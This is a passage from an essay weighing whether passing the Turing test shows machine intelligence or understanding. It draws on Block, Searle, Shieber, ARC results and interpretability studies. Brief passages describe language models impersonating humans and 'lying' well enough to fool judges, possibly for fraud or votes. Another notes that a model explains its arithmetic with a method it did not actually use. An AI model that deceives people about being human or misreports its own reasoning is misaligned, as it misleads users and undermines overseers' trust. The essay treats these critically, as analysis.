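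More recently, in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI systems. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems, although the added details don't affect the answers.

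Mitchell's point matters for the Turing test because a short conversation reveals much about a person only if the ability to converse comes with other abilities. Dennett's defence of quick probes relied on a similar connection. If a model's abilities are uneven, a judge who tests a few of them cannot safely assume the rest. However, newer models often avoid mistakes that critics found in older ones, so a list of errors is weaker evidence than showing that the same kind of error keeps recurring.

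Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" which researchers lack adequate ways to measure. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and warns against repeating the mistake people made with Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans could answer only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, because he was reacting to tiny movements that people made without realising it. Asking Hans more friendly questions would never have revealed this.

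### Learning or moving the goalposts?

Defenders of AI complain that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike. It also cites Hofstadter's argument that once a machine acquires an ability, people dismiss that ability as merely mechanical to keep seeing humans as special.

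Changing a standard is reasonable if a machine's success reveals a flaw in it. Deep Blue revealed one because it played superb chess but had no other ability. The three-party experiments also revealed flaws, by showing how heavily the verdicts depended on style and how much a persona could change the result. Some critics had also rejected the Turing test long before any machine came close to passing it. Marcus cites Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing it was not a sensible goal for AI.

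The charge has more force with another test that critics once favoured. Winograd schemas are ambiguous sentences like the one about the parade permit, and researchers built a competition around them to separate real understanding from imitation. In 2016 the best program got 58% right, far below the 90% it needed to pass, and in 2017 Marcus wrote that the necessary combination of language and common sense was "far out of reach for machines". Language models now handle such sentences easily, yet few critics have concluded that the models understand them. Unless these critics can show that the models use a shortcut, they seem to have changed the standard after the models met it.

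### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He distinguished this from skill itself. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. By this standard, conversation is a poor test for a language model because the model has been trained mostly on language.

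Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of unfamiliar puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original version in December 2024, and 88% with far more computing power. Leading models at first scored in single digits on a harder version released in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% in February 2026. The third version, released the next month, replaced the grids with small games without instructions, and counts how many moves a player needs. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. The gains on the second version suggest that these low scores may not last long.

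High scores on ARC are better evidence of intelligence than a win in the Turing test, because the puzzles are new and a solver gains nothing by seeming human. But scores can still overstate or understate how well a model grasps the puzzles. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked models to state the rules they had used on a simpler set of similar puzzles. The best models often gave rules that relied on superficial features of the grids, and identified the intended idea considerably less often than people did. When the models received the puzzles as images, however, they sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it.

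### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. The Turing test examines only performance. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models do not share human competence and cannot explain it. Chomsky thinks children can learn a language from relatively little data because the human mind is built to learn only certain kinds of language. No known human language, for example, has a grammatical rule that depends on counting a fixed number of words. The essay claimed that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well, and so reveal nothing about why human languages are the way they are.

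Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They created impossible languages by distorting English text, for example by shuffling the words, reversing them or placing a verb's ending four words after the verb. They trained small copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions, which contradicts the essay's claim. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv and colleagues repeated the test with more languages and more kinds of distortion. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version just as easily as the real one.

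The later result supports Chomsky's view that these models don't share the limits on human language learning. That matters a lot to linguists who want to explain how humans learn language, but it is less relevant to whether a machine understands English, because a mind that could learn languages no child could learn might still understand English.

### Seeing minds in chatbots

Joseph Weizenbaum was shocked by how people reacted to ELIZA, the program he created. At a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 marking 75 years since Turing's paper, the computer scientist Alan Kay recalled Weizenbaum's remark that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the speakers agreed the test should be retired, largely because people are easily fooled. In *Reflections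 on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell told Riley (2026) that Weizenbaum had worried about people trusting such systems too much, and that the worry is still relevant.

Surveys suggest that public beliefs are more mixed. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience. Two thirds gave it more than the lowest possible rating, and people who used it more tended to rate it higher. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) asked 838 US adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median answer was 5% for 2024 and 30% for 2034, compared with 1% and 25% among AI researchers.

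Many people, then, will not rule out that a chatbot has experiences, but far fewer seem convinced that one does. Both surveys measured beliefs about experience, which is not the same as understanding. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about impressions people form in conversation, particularly if using a chatbot makes it seem more like a person.

### The ability to impersonate

Passing the test shows that a machine can impersonate a human, and this finding does not depend on any theory of thought. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Cameron Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, adding that they seem to be really good at it. Benjamin Bergen said people might use such bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. The test may understate this risk, because the interrogators knew that one witness was a machine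 and were trying to identify it, while people chatting online often have no such suspicion. However, the models only had to pass as strangers for up to 15 minutes, which is much easier than imitating somebody's friend for a month.

Dennett, the test's best-known defender, came to see machines' ability to pass as people as a serious danger. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic, he compared such machines to counterfeit money, which makes everyone less willing to trust real notes. He feared that fake people would damage trust between real people in the same way, and with it the freedom that depends on people's ability to inform themselves and one another. He wanted governments to outlaw making or passing on counterfeit people, with heavy penalties, and to require hidden marks that devices could detect, as photocopiers detect banknotes.

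Legislators have so far chosen milder rules. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which companies design to meet people's social needs. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must clearly tell them that the chatbot is artificial. The duty therefore depends on a question close to Turing's. The law does little about deliberate impersonation, since a fraudster who gives a language model a false name is unlikely to add the notice.

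## Whether it matters how the answers are produced

A judge in the Turing test sees a machine's answers but not how it produces them. Ned Block argued that this process can determine whether the answers are intelligent, a view he called psychologism. If he is right, even a perfect conversation would not settle whether the machine thinks, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

### Block's look-up machine

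In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block revised the definition of intelligence as passing the Turing test before attacking it. The original definition makes intelligence depend on the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one because they are gullible. Block therefore left out the judges and required only that the replies be sensible. He also defined intelligence by what a system is capable of doing rather than what it actually does, since a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, is still intelligent. On the revised definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

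He then described a machine that fits this definition. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. In principle, a large team could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the second message, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth, and so on for the hour.

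The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type, so the repaired definition counts it as intelligent. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers could say, "I thought of that." He concluded that being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

Block denied that he had merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. He described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who discovered the trick would stop thinking him a genius. They would not need a new definition of intelligence to do so, because people already accept that a performance can reflect someone else's intelligence.

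Block thought a machine could be intelligent without working like a human brain. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds work quite differently, and said that denying their intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He excluded only processing that is too simple, such as looking up replies. So the differences between a language model and a brain don't by themselves count against the model. Its processing would have to be rich enough, though Block admitted he could not say exactly what this richness was.

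### What the argument refutes

Block's machine refutes the definitional reading of the Turing test even if nobody could build it, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. It doesn't refute the evidential reading, because evidence can be good without being infallible. A high temperature reading is evidence of an infection even though a child can fake one by holding the thermometer against a lamp.

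*Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) argues that Block misread his own example. On this view, the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. One might point out, for instance, that the machine could not discuss news that broke after the programmers had finished. Block had already replied that an intelligent castaway could not discuss the news either. The objection works only if the machine's conversation has a flaw that no intelligent person would share, and such a flaw is hard to find when every reply is sensible by design.

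McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether Block's table-lookup machine is unintelligent. Suppose scientists wrote a program that reproduced the workings of a human mind, and other software automatically converted it into a table of all its possible replies. McDermott argues that anyone who thought the original program had a mind should say the same of the table. An obvious reply is that the table only records thinking that happened earlier, when the software worked out the entries. But no programmer thought of the replies in this version, so Block can't credit the programmers with the intelligence behind them. He had already said that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple.

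### Why no such table could exist

Block estimated that an hour's conversation could go in about 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett suggested amending the definition to count a system as intelligent if it replies sensibly without resources that grow exponentially. Block replied that this amendment concedes his point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine. He was right, but defenders of the test can accept the condition if a conversation can show that a machine meets it.

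Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that a sample of conversations can show whether a machine has a general ability to converse. He compares the test to throwing darts at random at a board you cannot see. If three quarters of them land in a red area, most of the board is probably red. Similarly, a machine that can handle most of a random sample of conversations can probably handle a large share of all possible ones. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling three quarters of a random sample would be at most about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

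A machine that relied on memory would need a stored reply for nearly all the conversations it could handle, including those that nobody tried. Shieber generously assumed that the universe could hold 10^200 bits of information, and calculated that a table of that size would cover less than a minute of conversation. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduced the limit to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time signals take to cross the store. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density would cover less than six seconds.

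Shieber rejects Block's argument that passing the test doesn't prove intelligence, though he doesn't claim that passing does prove it. His statistics assume that the judges sample conversations at random, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which is a narrow and predictable part of what they could have typed.

A similar calculation shows that the language models in those experiments were not look-up tables. The five-minute games had a median of eight messages, or about four turns each for the interrogator and the witness. If the interrogator had only a million possible messages to choose from at each turn, far fewer than English allows, a table would need 10^6 replies for the first turn, 10^12 for the second and 10^24 for the fourth. LLaMa-3.1-405B has roughly 4 × 10^11 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the table would need more than two trillion replies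 for each parameter. The 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages, and eleven turns would require about 10^66 replies, roughly the number of atoms in a billion Suns.

The model therefore cannot be storing whole conversations, and must construct its replies from something smaller. That doesn't show understanding, because ELIZA didn't store whole conversations either. A few hundred lines of code let it respond to any message, for example by spotting the word "father" and asking about the user's father. Block suggested combining some stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks, and thought the resulting program might do as well in a long test as ordinary people, who get bored and distracted.

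Block told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026 that he still believes his example "conclusively refuted" the Turing test. He made a different complaint about language models, that they can state the rules of arithmetic and chess but do not use them. He cited mistakes by older models, such as treating 5.11 as larger than 5.9, but these are weak evidence about systems that now prove major theorems.

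Block's main doubts are about machine consciousness, which he separates from reasoning. A computer can simulate freezing without anything freezing, and he thinks it may also be able to simulate consciousness without being conscious. But he said there is a good case that a machine carrying out the computations involved in reasoning really is reasoning. Block rejects the Turing test but is fairly open to the idea that a machine could think.

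### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle made a broader argument, which applies to every program and not only the very simple kind that Block excluded. He imagined himself in a room, receiving questions written in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows an English rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

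According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. But this doesn't rule out the systems reply, because by following the rules he might be running a second mind whose understanding he did not share, much as one computer can run a simulation of another.

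The story also relies on our intuition about a process nobody could carry out. To produce one word with LLaMa-3.1-405B, Searle would have to do around 800 billion additions and multiplications. At one a second, that would take about 25,000 years. Block describes how the philosopher William Lycan warned about such intuitions. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience.

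*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, published in the newsletter Nonzero, argues that language models fatally undermine Searle's argument. Their fluency alone cannot undermine it, because Searle assumed perfect fluency from the start. Discoveries about their internal processing might persuade other people, but Searle could describe whatever researchers found as more symbol manipulation. His argument is about computation in general, so it gives no reason to think one model understands less than another.

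### Connecting words to the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made Searle's worry more specific in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition led only to more symbols. Harnad concluded that some words must be grounded, or connected to things directly, through the ability to recognise and handle what they name. Not every word needs this, because the rest can be defined using the grounded ones. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), which Harnad co-wrote, found that about 1% of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the others. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he was impressed by what ChatGPT could do but denied that it understood, because none of its words had this direct connection.

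The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

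Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 a plea for help from someone chased by a bear, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice. The octopus in their thought experiment had read only two people's messages, while language models are trained on hiking guides and accounts of bear attacks. So the example no longer shows that a system trained on text will fail to give useful advice in an emergency. The remaining claim is that even good advice means nothing to a system that has had no contact with bears.

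People can talk about Aristotle without having met him because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that if training with human feedback rewards a model for getting facts right, its internal states may acquire the function of keeping track of those facts.

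Many current models also learn from images and sound. GPT-4.5 could take images as input, which gave it a connection to the world that the octopus lacked. But it could not handle physical objects, which is the ability Harnad has in mind. LLaMa 3.1 learned from text alone and still won 56% of its five-minute games with the persona prompt, so a machine can do well in the test without learning from images.

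These replies make a good case that a model's words can refer to things, but understanding requires more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people knew the difference. A language model might likewise refer to bears while understanding little about them. How much it understands depends on what it can do with the information it has about bears, and researchers can now investigate this partly by examining the model itself.

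### Looking inside the models

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran an early experiment with the board game Othello, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network on lists of moves without giving it any description of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different position, the network usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

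The last step matters most because it shows that the network used the information. Under psychologism, this is evidence that its processing involves more than stringing together familiar moves, though only in one board game.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built an approximation of the model that is easier to interpret and identified "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. They then traced how features influenced one another and changed some of them in the original model to check these influences.

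In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore combined two facts to reach its original answer, although a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. In another test, the model continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

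Both results count in the model's favour under psychologism. In the poem, a model trained to predict the next word was preparing for a word several places ahead. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

The same study supports Block's remark about rules. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the answer and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one. The model could state that rule but had reached the correct answer by a different method.

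This weakens Turing's comparison between his test and an oral examination. Rapaport raises this problem with an example from the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It replied that the text was about someone called Vera, which is a woman's name. That may be the actual reason, or it may be a plausible story it made up afterwards, like the explanations some patients give after surgeons separate the two halves of their brains. A good explanation shows that a model can justify its answer, but not that it reached the answer by that reasoning.

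Other research has found that networks can predict accurately without the understanding one might expect. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, which it should have learned easily if it had discovered Newton's law of gravity. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. The researchers also found that networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves.

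Under psychologism, this is a good reason not to credit the orbit network with understanding gravity. It also shows that the pressure to predict well, which Hinton and Sutskever's argument relies on, doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the deeper principle. But the orbit network had seen only orbits, whereas a language model learns from text that includes physics textbooks. Using shortcuts also doesn't rule out all understanding, since people can catch a ball without knowing the laws of motion.

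### Looking inside people

Defenders of the Turing test can reply that these objections hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Rapaport points out that we don't decide whether someone is intelligent by examining how their neurons fire. In his view, the judge's response to the output is what matters, and the process is relevant only if its output wouldn't satisfy a demanding judge.

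People rarely look inside one another's heads, but they sometimes do when behaviour isn't enough. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman who had shown no behavioural sign of awareness since a car accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. The researchers concluded that she understood them. They treated behaviour as a sign of thought, and relied on brain activity when that sign was missing.

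We also have less need to check how most people produce their answers. They have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did, so we have little reason to suspect a radically different process. Language models have a different structure and history, so we learn more by examining their internal processing. Still, Rapaport's point limits what critics can demand. Nobody has traced every step by which a person understands a sentence, so it would be unreasonable to require this of a machine.

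Rapaport also quotes Turing's 1948 remark that we are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. If so, any complete explanation of a language model would make it seem unintelligent. The Anthropic study suggests otherwise, because learning that the model had a rhyme ready before it began the line makes it seem more intelligent.
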